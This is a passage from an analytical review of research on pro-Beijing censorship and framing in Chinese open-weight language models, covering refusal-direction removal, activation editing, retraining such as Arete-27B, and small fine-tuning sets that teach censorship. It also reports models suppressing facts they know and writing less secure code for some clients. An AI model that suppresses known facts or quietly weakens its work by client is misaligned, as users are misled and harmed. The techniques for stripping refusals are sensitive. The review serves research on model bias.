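Naseh and colleagues took most of their prompts from Reddit and Twitter, whereas Rager and colleagues searched for subjects that led to refusals. The two studies may also have run the model differently. In nearly all the refusals that Rager and colleagues examined, the model had skipped its reasoning, but Naseh and colleagues almost never saw a distilled model do that. Neither result gives a general refusal rate for the model, but the refusals that Rager and colleagues found must come from DeepSeek's training, because Llama without that training answered questions on the same subjects.

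There is less evidence about framing. Rager and colleagues noticed that the distilled Llama sometimes gave longer answers in line with the Party's positions, but they did not count these answers or score ordinary Llama's answers for slant. Naseh and colleagues counted formulaic answers and found none in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama models. Their count might have missed answers in which a model reasoned at length and then defended Beijing in its own words. So Chinese post-training data can make an American base model give pro-government answers, but nobody has measured how often DeepSeek's data had this effect.

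The distillations onto Qwen used the same data as those onto Llama, but started from a Chinese base model. They censored between 0.26 and 0.30 per cent of the prompts, barely more than the Llama versions. Because both groups' rates were so close to zero, the test could hardly have detected an effect of the base model.

DeepSeek's examples probably contained few censored answers, because a model needs very few to learn to censor. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's formulaic answers on Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a released Qwen 2.5 model on the mixture. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. With only 10 added answers, the rate was 82 per cent, and it was 98.5 per cent when the researchers replaced those 10 with a stock refusal. Censorship also spread to other Chinese political subjects. The starting model was Chinese and already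 post-trained, so it may have learned some of these answers easily. The experiment would be more informative with a Llama base.

The opposite combination, a Chinese base model with only American post-training, is harder to find. R1 1776 and Arete-27B both had Chinese post-training before American companies retrained them, so any remaining slant could come from pretraining or from the Chinese post-training. A cleaner test would be to post-train a Qwen base model on the published post-training data of an American model.

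### What open training data can show

OLMo 3 is such a model. Its American developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its pretraining corpus, much of its post-training data and copies of the model saved between stages. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used these to follow the model's political opinions through training.

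One study used language models to classify samples of English documents from each training stage. The main pretraining corpus had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, while the fine-tuning examples had 6.28. Political documents were rarer in the post-training data.

For eight policy issues, including migration and the welfare state, Ceron and colleagues also calculated the stance of each dataset as

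stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. They then had the model agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, wording each statement in 72 ways and sampling 30 answers to each wording. Across the eight issues, the base model's stances had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its main pretraining corpus. After fine-tuning, the correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96. The model's opinions pointed in the same direction throughout, although the base model's were weaker, partly because base models often fail to follow the instructions in a prompt.

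OLMo's politics were therefore largely in place before post-training, unlike Qwen's preference for China in Bladon and Bent's test. The two findings are compatible because OLMo's post-training data leaned the same way as its corpus, whereas a Chinese developer has a legal reason to change what its model learned. But since OLMo's datasets all lean the same way, the correlations cannot separate their effects. A model that learned its opinions only from pretraining would still agree with the post-training data. The correlations also rest on only eight issues.

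Ceron and colleagues did not test opinions about the Chinese government, but if Alibaba published its training data, researchers could apply the same method to Xinjiang. They could count how many documents at each stage affirm or deny the detentions, then check whether the base model's answers match the pretraining documents and the released model's answers match the post-training documents. They could also repeat the post-training without the political examples to measure their effect directly.

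### When the base model is not a clean "before"

All these comparisons assume that a base model has learned only from ordinary text, which is less true than it used to be. Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents, and in OLMo 3's case this stage took the last tenth of the computing. The set may include example instructions with answers, or text written by other models. Even an unfiltered corpus includes chatbot transcripts from the web, written by models that some company had already post-trained.

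The preferences of GLM's base model among the eight countries varied much more than those of the other base models. Post-training reduced this variation in GLM but increased it in the other six families. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's base model had already been trained on instruction data, but they couldn't confirm this and excluded the model from their claim that base models are close to neutral.

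The direction of the error depends on what the extra data contained. If Alibaba put official answers about Xinjiang into the last part of pretraining, the base model would already give them, and researchers comparing it with the released model would wrongly attribute them to web text. If the extra data came from an American chatbot trained to give balanced answers, the base model would look more neutral than one trained only on the Chinese web text, and post-training would seem to add more slant than it would have added to that model.

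A developer can also make deliberate political choices in ordinary pretraining. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe a "mainstream values corpus" that the *People's Daily* developed to give Chinese AI companies politically safe training data. A company could use this corpus in pretraining or post-training. If it used the corpus in pretraining, the base model would already show the slant, and a comparison before and after post-training would correctly attribute it to pretraining, even though it came from a deliberate choice of data and not from whatever text was on the web.

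Testing copies of a model saved throughout training would reduce these problems, because researchers could see when the answers changed and what data the developer was using at the time. Bladon and Bent recommend this approach, but the developers of the models they tested do not disclose enough about how they trained them for anyone to use it.

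## What happens to the framing when refusals are removed

Anyone who downloads a released model can edit it, even if the developer never published the base model. The best-known edit, refusal removal, stops a model from refusing without teaching it new answers. Hobbyists share the edited models as "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions, and people who install an edited Chinese model may expect it to discuss Taiwan and Tiananmen freely. Whether it does depends on how closely refusing and pro-government framing are connected inside the model.

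### How refusal removal works

As a model processes a question, each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that later layers use to work out the reply. A direction is a fixed combination of those numbers, and researchers can measure how far an activation extends along it. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues compared chat models' activations on harmful and harmless requests and found that refusal depended largely on one direction. Suppressing it made the models answer, and strengthening it made them refuse. Ko (2026) points out in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* that neither the search for this direction nor the usual checks after suppressing it involve political opinions.

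A toy case shows what the edit can reach. Suppose an activation is the sum of 4 units along a refusal direction and 3 units along a framing direction, which makes official wording more likely. Refusal removal deletes whatever lies along the refusal direction. If the two directions are at right angles, all 3 units of framing remain, and the model answers with as much slant as before. If the directions overlap, some of the framing goes too, and the length of what remains is

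3 × √(1 − c²)

where c is the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, about 2.6 units remain. Halving the framing would take a cosine of about 0.87.

The effect on the answer could be larger than you would expect from the 2.6. At 60 degrees, half of the 4 refusal units also count towards official wording. If a later layer used the activation's component along the framing direction, that value would be 5 before the edit and 2.25 after it.

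García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) found in *Refusal Steering* that the signal for political refusals in Qwen3 models spreads across many dimensions, so a single direction is at best a good approximation of it.

### Recognising a subject and choosing an answer

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, measured the cosine between two directions in five downloadable models. One direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separated questions on subjects sensitive in China from similar questions on other subjects. In Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi and Microsoft's Phi, the cosine was close to zero, which in the toy case would leave almost all of the framing. In GLM it reached 0.93 in the early layers, which would leave about 1.1 units, but it fell to 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions. The political directions mark a sensitive subject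 regardless of what the model says about it, so they are only a rough substitute for a framing direction.

Models can recognise sensitive subjects whether or not they are censored. Frank trained simple classifiers to pick out the sensitive questions from the models' activations. They were perfect on their training questions, but so were classifiers trained to separate food from technology or to fit randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 questions and thousands of activation values for each, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. Frank therefore trained the classifiers on five political topics and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was between 94 and 100 per cent in eight models, including Phi.

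The models responded very differently to the same content. Human reviewers read four models' answers to 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. An answer could fall into more than one category.

| Model | Propaganda framing | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
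| Phi-4-mini | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

The reviewers found no refusals from Qwen or DeepSeek, so there were none to remove, although an automatic count found one from Qwen and two from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model is a small distillation of R1 onto Qwen. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship when they tested such models in English. The language of the questions, their hostile wording and the broader definition of propaganda could all have contributed to the difference between the two studies' results.

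Frank also tried to change the answers, mainly by removing the political direction rather than the refusal direction. Refusals disappeared, and Frank describes the edit as eliminating censorship in most of the models. Human coders found a smaller change. Across GLM, DeepSeek and Phi, they judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the edit and 17 afterwards, while answers that evaded the question in the Party's favour fell from six to four. Differences this small could easily be chance. GLM and Phi also had little propaganda to remove, at least judging by their Chinese answers.

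The same edit went badly wrong in Qwen3-8B. Of its 96 answers, 1 per cent were accurate and 39 per cent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that the removed direction carried knowledge of the subject as well as the instruction to censor it. When Frank removed Qwen3-8B's refusal direction instead, none of the 48 answers described the wrong event and 13 per cent were partly factual, but none was fully accurate and 35 per cent were still refusals. Both sets of answers combine weak and strong versions of the edit, so a carefully adjusted edit might do better.

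As controls, Frank removed three directions unrelated to politics: one for sentiment, one for formality and a random one. This changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points in any model. In the Chinese test, the four models gave 29 propaganda answers out of 64 when unaltered and 29 out of 64 under the control intervention, so the unrelated change did not remove the framing. The percentages in the table combine both conditions. Frank does not report how removing the political direction affected the Chinese answers, which would have been the most useful test of framing.

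*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* comes closer to that test. A crosscoder breaks down the activations of two models into features, which often correspond to a recognisable subject or behaviour, and helps researchers find those that only one model has. The study compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square when the feature was left unchanged. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer.

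The researchers then varied the feature's strength on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Strengthening the feature increased agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and weakening it reduced agreement, while the answers stayed coherent. Similar changes to Llama had almost no effect. Strengthening the feature in Qwen on questions about other countries made the model start writing about the Party, so this was not a general propaganda feature. A more specific feature for China's claim to Taiwan appeared in only some training runs of the crosscoder.

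In Qwen3, one feature can influence both whether the model refuses and how it frames an answer. Editing that feature might change framing that ordinary refusal removal leaves unchanged. The study found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen3 base, so this is weak confirmation. The shared base also leaves open which stage of training produced the feature, and the study makes no claim about that.

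### A Qwen model that no longer refuses

Ko tested refusal removal directly by comparing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a version that hobbyists had edited to stop it refusing. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored answers by how closely they agreed with the position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Ko asked each version 27 open questions, three times each in traditional Chinese, simplified Chinese and English. The original refused 26 of 243 times, including 23 of the 27 times it was asked about 1989, while the edited version never refused.

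To measure framing, Ko asked the models to affirm or reject pairs of opposing statements, such as "Taiwan is not under the jurisdiction of the PRC" and "Taiwan belongs to the PRC". The score for a pair is

P(yes to the Taiwanese side) − P(yes to Beijing's side)

so +1 is complete agreement with Taiwan's position and −1 complete agreement with Beijing's. For pairs about 1989, the documented record takes the place of Taiwan's position.

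| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty score, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Sovereignty score, refusals removed | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Score on 1989, original | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Score on 1989, refusals removed | +0.52 | +0.42 | +0.67 |
| Probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the PRC, original | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
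| The same, refusals removed | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Removing refusals reduced the pro-government framing, and by more on 1989 than on Taiwan. The original model barely distinguished between the statement that the army fired on civilians and its denial, while the edited model clearly favoured the statement. The edited model still usually affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic in all three forms of writing.

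The open answers changed in the same uneven way. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared in 166 of the original's 243 answers and in 115 of the edited version's. Some of the edited version's answers still used the government's term for the events of 1989, "political turmoil", without attributing it. Its answers in simplified Chinese tended to accept both that the movement was a "counter-revolutionary riot" and that it was a peaceful movement for democracy.

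Ko ran the same comparison on Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia. The original model had refused only once in 243 answers, and removing refusals raised its sovereignty scores by at most 0.06. But the edit also made the model more likely to answer yes to almost anything. In traditional Chinese, its probability of saying that Taiwan is a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and its probability of saying that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60. A researcher who asked only the second question would have concluded that removing refusals had exposed a hidden pro-Beijing view. Ko had formed that hypothesis after a small pilot, but the full test did not support it.

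Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, similarly claims that removing safety training brings out a bias already in the weights. Mills relies on an October 2026 test by Hirundo, a company that has also published a retrained Qwen model. In that test, close to nine in ten of a Qwen model's answers on sensitive subjects showed censorship, political bias or propaganda. But Mills does not identify the model or say that anyone had removed its refusals. The figure may therefore describe an ordinary Qwen model, so it cannot show what bias remains after refusals are removed.

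Ko's results are better evidence, with some reservations. Both models were heavily compressed, to about 2 bits per weight, which may have affected their answers or the edit that removed refusals. Ko did not make the edits, and the editor of the Qwen version stored some weights more precisely than in the original, so removing refusals may not explain the whole change. Independent raters have not yet scored the open answers.

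The framing that remained was easy to override. Ko gave the edited Qwen a four-sentence instruction stating that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction, and its sovereignty scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97. Because the instruction supplied the answers, the result shows that the model follows the claims in its instructions, and Ko expects that an instruction with the opposite claims would work as well.

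### Edits that claim to remove more

Interpretic AI, another company that publishes modified models, reports a much larger effect in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. The company edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, then put Pan and Xu's questions to the original and edited versions in Chinese. On the 113 sensitive questions, another language model marked 98 of the original's answers as censored (86.7 per cent) and 4 of the edited version's (3.5 per cent).

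Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. The edit may have suppressed only refusals, or it may have changed the model in other ways. Interpretic also doesn't name the judge or say whether anyone checked the judge's verdicts by hand. The company warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct, so the judge may have labeled a fluent official account as uncensored.

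The original model's 98 censored answers may not all have been refusals. On subjects other than 1989, Ko's unedited Qwen3.8 model refused only 3 times in 216 answers, and Vals AI found that most recent Chinese models seldom refuse. If Qwen3.8-27B behaves similarly, the judge must have counted many slanted answers as censored. In that case, either the edit also changed the framing, or the judge was more lenient with the edited version. But Pan and Xu asked about many dissidents and protests, so Qwen3.8-27B may have refused most of their questions. Publishing the 226 answers would do much to settle this. As of 1 November 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test.

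García-Ferrero and colleagues explicitly defined refusal broadly, to include government narratives, deflections and omissions. Their judge therefore counted Qwen3-Next's reply that public discourse in China "remains vibrant" as a refusal, even though it was a complete answer. To find the refusal direction, they compared politically sensitive prompts about China with ordinary questions about China, so the direction may combine refusing with framing.

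The paper reports that its edit removed political refusals almost completely, while the model continued to refuse harmful requests. Because the paper's definition of political refusal includes pro-government framing, the result suggests that an edit can reduce such framing if researchers target it. However, a single score for refusals and framing together cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

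Refusal is hard to separate from framing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that when Chinese models restrict a political answer in Chinese, they deflect or give qualified help more often than they refuse outright. Yang and colleagues include an example of a refusal that also openly endorses the government's position. Removing the refusal from such a reply could leave the endorsement in place.

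### Whether the models hold the suppressed facts

Editing a model cannot make it reveal facts it never learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested whether Qwen3 models have learned the facts they usually leave out. The test used 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong, Tiananmen and the treatment of Uyghurs, and more than 1,500 facts that belonged in the answers. One American model supplied the facts and another checked them.

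Over ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26 per cent of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the sensitive subjects, it gave 73 per cent. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have learned them. The researchers also found that examples generated by the censored models generally worked better than examples from Western models, which makes it unlikely that the facts came from a Western model.

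The 73 per cent does not apply to every censored subject. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that another Qwen3 model answered badly, but they preferred questions it sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused. This favoured subjects Qwen3 was likely to know something about. But the model may also know some of the remaining 27 per cent, even though it did not mention them in ten attempts.

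Two simpler methods worked without any training. One had the model continue plain text, much as a base model would, instead of replying in a chat. The other put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. Both methods also drew more facts from much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B. None of the methods the researchers tried eliminated false answers.

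They also tested versions of the Qwen3 models with refusals removed, but do not list refusal removal among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers. They had chosen questions that tended to produce falsehoods, and they expect refusal removal would easily do best on questions the models always refuse. This result is consistent with refusal removal helping much more when a model won't answer than when it makes false claims.

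The models also seem able to recognise many of their own false statements. When a Qwen model was shown its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged whether the answer was false almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Frank's Qwen3-8B, which wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, therefore probably had the relevant facts until the edit disrupted them. An invented answer from an edited model is poor evidence that its training corpus lacked the facts.

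Casademunt and colleagues conclude that developers trained the models to suppress information they had learned. Occasional truthful answers do not prove this, because a corpus that contained both accounts could also produce a mixture of answers. The rise from 26 to 73 per cent is stronger evidence. The general honesty training included no reporting on Xinjiang, so something other than a lack of information had kept the models from stating the facts. Political post-training could have been the cause, but the honesty examples may instead have made the models more likely to draw on the kind of source that reports such facts, without undoing anything from their developers' training.

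### Four cases

Refusals and pro-government answers can each come from the pretraining corpus or from post-training, which gives four cases. The table shows what removing refusals would probably do in each case.

| | From the corpus | From post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | Works if the model refuses in the usual way, but can release only facts that the corpus contained | Usually works, though a memorised evasion may survive |
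| **Framing** | Leaves the account that the corpus made most probable | Removes only what overlaps with refusing |

Refusals copied from the corpus are the rarest case, and the edit would probably make the model answer. If censors had removed the relevant facts from the corpus, though, the new answer would be vague or invented. People developed the edit to remove refusals taught in post-training, and Qwen's refusals about 1989, which disappeared after the edit, were probably of this kind.

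Removing refusals should do little to change framing that comes from the corpus, because the model is giving its most probable answer, not refusing. Ko's Taiwan results fit this explanation. After refusals were removed, both models still agreed with Beijing more in simplified than in traditional characters, by 0.35 on the scale for Qwen and 0.51 for Nvidia's model. They showed almost no such gap on statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. In Ko's sample of 740,000 Chinese web pages, pages mentioning Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones.

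The name used for Taiwan also affected the answer. In English, the edited Qwen's probability of answering yes was 0.80 for the statement that "Taiwan" is part of the People's Republic, but only 0.09 when the statement named the Republic of China (Taiwan). Chinese official texts constantly repeat the first claim, and their writers have little reason to make the second. Ko suggests that the second statement therefore falls outside the formula the model learned, or that the longer name signals a Taiwanese source.

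None of this proves that the remaining framing came from the corpus. A developer could have taught Qwen the same formula in post-training. Even Nvidia's model may have learned it there, because the company used Qwen, Kimi and GLM models to generate some of its post-training data. Nvidia filtered out nationalistic material when it trained the parent model, but does not say whether the filters covered Chinese-language text.

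An answer that survives refusal removal did not necessarily come from the corpus, as Nvidia's model shows. When Ko asked it in Chinese whether it supported Taiwanese independence, it usually avoided the question, replying only that it was a language model trained by Nvidia researchers. Since the reply names Nvidia, the model almost certainly learned it in post-training. It gave this reply in four of six attempts before the edit and four of six afterwards. The edit was only partly effective in some components of this model, so a more complete one might have had more effect.

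Framing taught in post-training is even less likely to depend on the refusal direction. If a developer's example replies state that the Xinjiang camps are vocational centres, the model learns to give that answer, not to decline, so suppressing refusals probably wouldn't undo the training.

When the framing decreases along with the refusals, post-training becomes a more likely source of it. A developer might teach refusals, stock openings and a preference for official accounts in the same set of examples, and the model could learn to rely on overlapping directions for all of them. Ko explains the partial loss of Qwen's stock phrases this way. The wording could still have come from the corpus, though, and framing that remains after refusals are removed could have come from either stage.

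A controlled experiment could measure how much of the framing taught in post-training survives the removal of refusals. Researchers could take an American model that describes the camps as foreign reporters do and train two copies to give the official account, with one also trained to refuse related questions. They would then remove refusals from both. If the copy trained only on the official account kept its slant and the other lost some of it, the effect of removing refusals would depend on how the developer had taught the framing, even though all of it came from post-training.

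## What happens to the framing when a model is retrained on different answers

After refusal removal, a model gives the account it was already most likely to give, while retraining trains it to give a different one. Whoever retrains the model collects questions that it answers badly, writes or generates better answers, and trains the released model on them with the same next-token objective as in fine-tuning. This makes the new answers more probable and the old ones less probable, since the probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one.

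Retraining a model on enough examples of a different answer will change what it says about the Xinjiang camps, whether the old answer came from the pretraining corpus or from post-training. Retraining can therefore make a model less pro-government, but it is a poor way to find out why the original was pro-government.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the official account of the camps 90 per cent of the time and the account in foreign reporting the other 10 per cent. The log-odds of the official account are ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. The table presents this figure as a sum of contributions from each stage of training.

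| Invented example | Corpus | Post-training | Retraining | Official account given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant from the corpus | +2.2 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| The same model, retrained | +2.2 | 0 | −4.4 | 10% |
| Slant from post-training | 0 | +2.2 | 0 | 90% |
| The same model, retrained | 0 | +2.2 | −4.4 | 10% |

The two retrained models answer identically, so their answers don't show where the slant came from. In both, the original +2.2 remains, and retraining adds −4.4, for a total of −2.2. If something later undid half of the retraining, the total would rise to 0, and the model would give the official account half the time. Retraining could also overwrite the original contribution, leaving nothing to return. In real models the contributions aren't separate like this, because every stage of training adjusts the same weights, but researchers can still test whether a slant comes back.

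### R1 1776

The American search company Perplexity made the best-known early attempt in 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 and released the result as R1 1776. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, reports more generally that independent groups fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it had suppressed, and that the new versions refused fewer political questions while keeping their ability to reason.

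Naseh and colleagues found that nearly all of R1's censored answers were formulaic praise of China rather than refusals. A retrained R1 could therefore stop refusing altogether and still give most of those answers.

Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which Perplexity made from the Llama distillation of R1. The model appeared uncensored when they searched for subjects it would refuse to discuss, but a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, again gave refusals in line with the Party's positions. Quantization adds no new training, so the most likely explanation is that Perplexity's training had suppressed the tendency to refuse without erasing it. Because Llama is an American model, the tendency probably came from DeepSeek's training data. Retraining can apparently suppress behaviour learned in post-training as well as a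 slant learned from the corpus.

### Arete-27B

The Texas company Nous Research released Arete-27B on 6 November 2026. It started from Qwen3.8-27B, the same model that Interpretic edited. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) says the aim was to reinforce Western values. The company published the weights, training data and test.

The training used about 52.8 million tokens in two passes, according to iXBT's Russian-language article *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*. Arete learned from the output of Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Nous Research had first planned to use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as the teacher, but found that it also leaned too far towards China. The company suspects that this lean came from Chinese models used in Nemotron's training. Ozerov's results for Vals AI are consistent with the choice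 of Inkling. In his chart, which seems to run from most to least pro-China, a different Nemotron model comes 12th of 25 and Inkling 19th.

A model trained on another model's text does not always inherit its political slant. When CTGT trained a model on text from DeepSeek V4 Flash, it expected the new model to inherit some censorship through "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even when the text is unrelated to that trait. Semafor reported that the DeepSeek model refused sensitive questions or whitewashed its answers, yet the new model acknowledged the internment of Uyghurs. CTGT had designed the new model for financial work, so its training text may have contained little about Chinese politics. By contrast, Naseh and colleagues used ten R1 answers about Taiwan to get a Qwen model to censor most other questions about Taiwan. The subject of the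 training text may matter more than the general leanings of the model that wrote it, and Nous Research needed text about politics.

Nous Research tested the original and retrained models on 803 prompts in seven categories: free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 per cent to 0.9 per cent, or from about 177 answers to 7. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, Nous Research says the new rate is in line with the Western models it tested and that the retrained model, Arete, can still carry out tasks as an agent.

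The 22 per cent is low compared with other tests of the same original model. Interpretic's judge marked 86.7 per cent of the model's answers to sensitive questions in Chinese as censored. Nous Research's categories extend well beyond the subjects Beijing censors, and a question about free markets is less likely to prompt the official line than one about Liu Xiaobo. An average over such varied questions is weak evidence of how Arete describes Taiwan or Xinjiang.

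The average score for factual accuracy rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. If only the 170 or so answers that no longer contained propaganda had improved, they would have had to gain about 3 points on average (0.66 × 803 / 170). Some of the other answers probably improved too, perhaps because they had been refusals or had left out facts without containing anything the test counted as propaganda. With an average below 3, the answers could still contain many omissions and mistakes, which a count of propaganda may miss.

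### Hirundo's coding model

Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a Qwen model for writing software, using a method it calls behavioural unlearning. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes this as extra training that makes a model forget one behaviour while keeping its other abilities. Such training can push a model away from its old answers as well as towards new ones, so it may differ from what Nous Research did.

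On CCPC-500, a 500-question test that Hirundo wrote itself, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 per cent (233 answers) to 4.0 per cent (20 answers). The count combines refusals with framing, so it does not show how much of the fall came from each.

The company also tested whether politics affected the code the model wrote. It had the original model write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence in the hidden instructions that named the client. Standard attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. When the instructions also asked for secure code, 74 per cent of the American contractor's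 programs were vulnerable, compared with 59 per cent of the neutral client's.

After retraining, none of these three gaps was statistically significant. Another comparison still found a significant gap between the American contractor and the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as the model now responding to the type of organisation instead of the country. Hirundo had chosen the task with the clearest gap from a set of 11. A gap chosen for its size tends to shrink when measured again, so chance may explain part of the improvement unless Hirundo remeasured the original gap after choosing the task.

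Hirundo argues that the result proves the gaps are in the model's weights. Even if they are, the result doesn't show whether they came from pretraining or post-training, since both change the weights. The company says it cannot tell whether anyone created the gaps on purpose.

### Who has checked the results

Nous Research, Hirundo and CTGT each tested their own product. anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's figures by 1 November.

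Ozerov's study comes closest to an outside check. He found that some fine-tuned Qwen models endorsed official positions less often than the originals and leaned less towards China overall. But he also found that the original lean "can still creep out". His study appeared on 12 October, more than three weeks before Arete, so that remark is about other models.

The China Media Project was more pessimistic in its report *Guided Intelligence*, which found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the "information guidance" in them, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*. This need not contradict the companies' figures, because a model retrained on one kind of question can do very well on a test of similar questions and still repeat the official line in other work. Nous Research published both its training data and its test, so anyone can check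 how similar they are.

### "Applied late" and "applied thin"

Nous Research also concludes, in a passage that Cybernews quotes, that bias in a Chinese model "is applied late, it is applied thin", reasoning that retraining on about fifty million tokens removed the bias without disturbing the underlying model.

This argument has some merit. Pretraining corpora now run to trillions of tokens, and 52.8 million tokens would be about one part in 190,000 of a ten-trillion-token corpus. If pro-government framing had built up over billions of words of state media, one might expect it to persist after so little retraining, or expect the model's other abilities to suffer when it changed.

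Other evidence points to late training in Qwen's case, including Bladon and Bent's comparison of its base and released versions and the instructions that Colville drew out of Qwen3. These findings make late training a reasonable guess, but they are independent of Arete.

Views learned in pretraining can also be changed with little further training, which weakens the inference. Llama 2's original answer that China is an autocracy presumably came from Meta's pretraining corpus, yet Waight and colleagues reversed it with at most 33 million tokens of scripted news, fewer than Nous Research used. By Nous Research's reasoning, that original answer would also have been shallow and learned late in training.

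Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so its opinions in Chinese may have been easier to overturn than Qwen's. Even so, the experiment undermines the argument's main premise, that a slant from the corpus would have been hard to change. Ko changed Qwen's answers about Taiwan with only four sentences of instructions and no training.

A little retraining can be enough to change the framing if the model has already learned both accounts, because retraining then only has to make one of them more probable. A developer could have created the original preference with a few thousand example replies, or it could have come from a corpus in which official accounts outnumbered critical ones. The amount of retraining needed is better evidence of how strongly a model prefers an account than of when it acquired the preference. A company could create a strong preference late in training by using millions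 of examples, and a corpus could produce a weak one that is easy to reverse.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and the pretraining data already reflects the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. Lin therefore rejects the assumption, implied by the phrase about not disturbing anything underneath, that the slant sits on top of a neutral model. In Lin's view, R1's censorship is a substantial part of what the model learned, and others can partly edit it. Lin calls it "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". DeepSeek's official app also adds its own filters.

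Lin's article is a conceptual argument and reports no new tests of R1, but it fits the retrained models better than Nous Research's description does. Their developers changed many answers with little training, and Ozerov still saw the original lean in some Qwen models. Arete is still built on Qwen, with whatever Qwen's corpus and Alibaba's post-training put there, and its new answers came from training on an American model's output.

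### Testing whether the slant is still there

Chinese is the obvious language for testing a model retrained in English. The effect of scripted news on Llama was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English, and retraining in English might likewise carry over only partly to Chinese. A model that changed its account of the camps in English but kept the old one in Chinese would still be slanted. Finnish would be less revealing. According to anoni.net, SpeechMap found that the original Qwen3 models censored most thoroughly in Chinese, also in English, and only sometimes in Finnish, so a good result in Finnish might have nothing to do with the retraining.

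The test in Chinese needs an American model for comparison. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) stresses Waight and colleagues' finding that chatbots repeat claims from state media without naming the source, so users can't see where the claims came from. American models do this too, and do it more in Chinese, so a retrained Qwen that matched them in Chinese could still have a slant from its corpus.

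Researchers can also ask about subjects that the retraining left out. They could remove every example about Taiwan from Nous Research's published data, retrain Qwen on the rest and ask it about Taiwan. If the model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, the retraining would have replaced only particular answers. Bladon and Bent's invented border disputes would be another good test of whether a retrained Qwen still favours China, since such scenarios are unlikely to appear in retraining data.

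Good results on new subjects would not prove that retraining had removed the slant. Colville's newsletter describes a study in *Nature* in which models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, began to give dangerous answers on many unrelated subjects after being trained on a very small set of dangerous examples. If the effect of a narrow set of examples can spread that far, retraining could hide a slant even on subjects that the new examples never mentioned.

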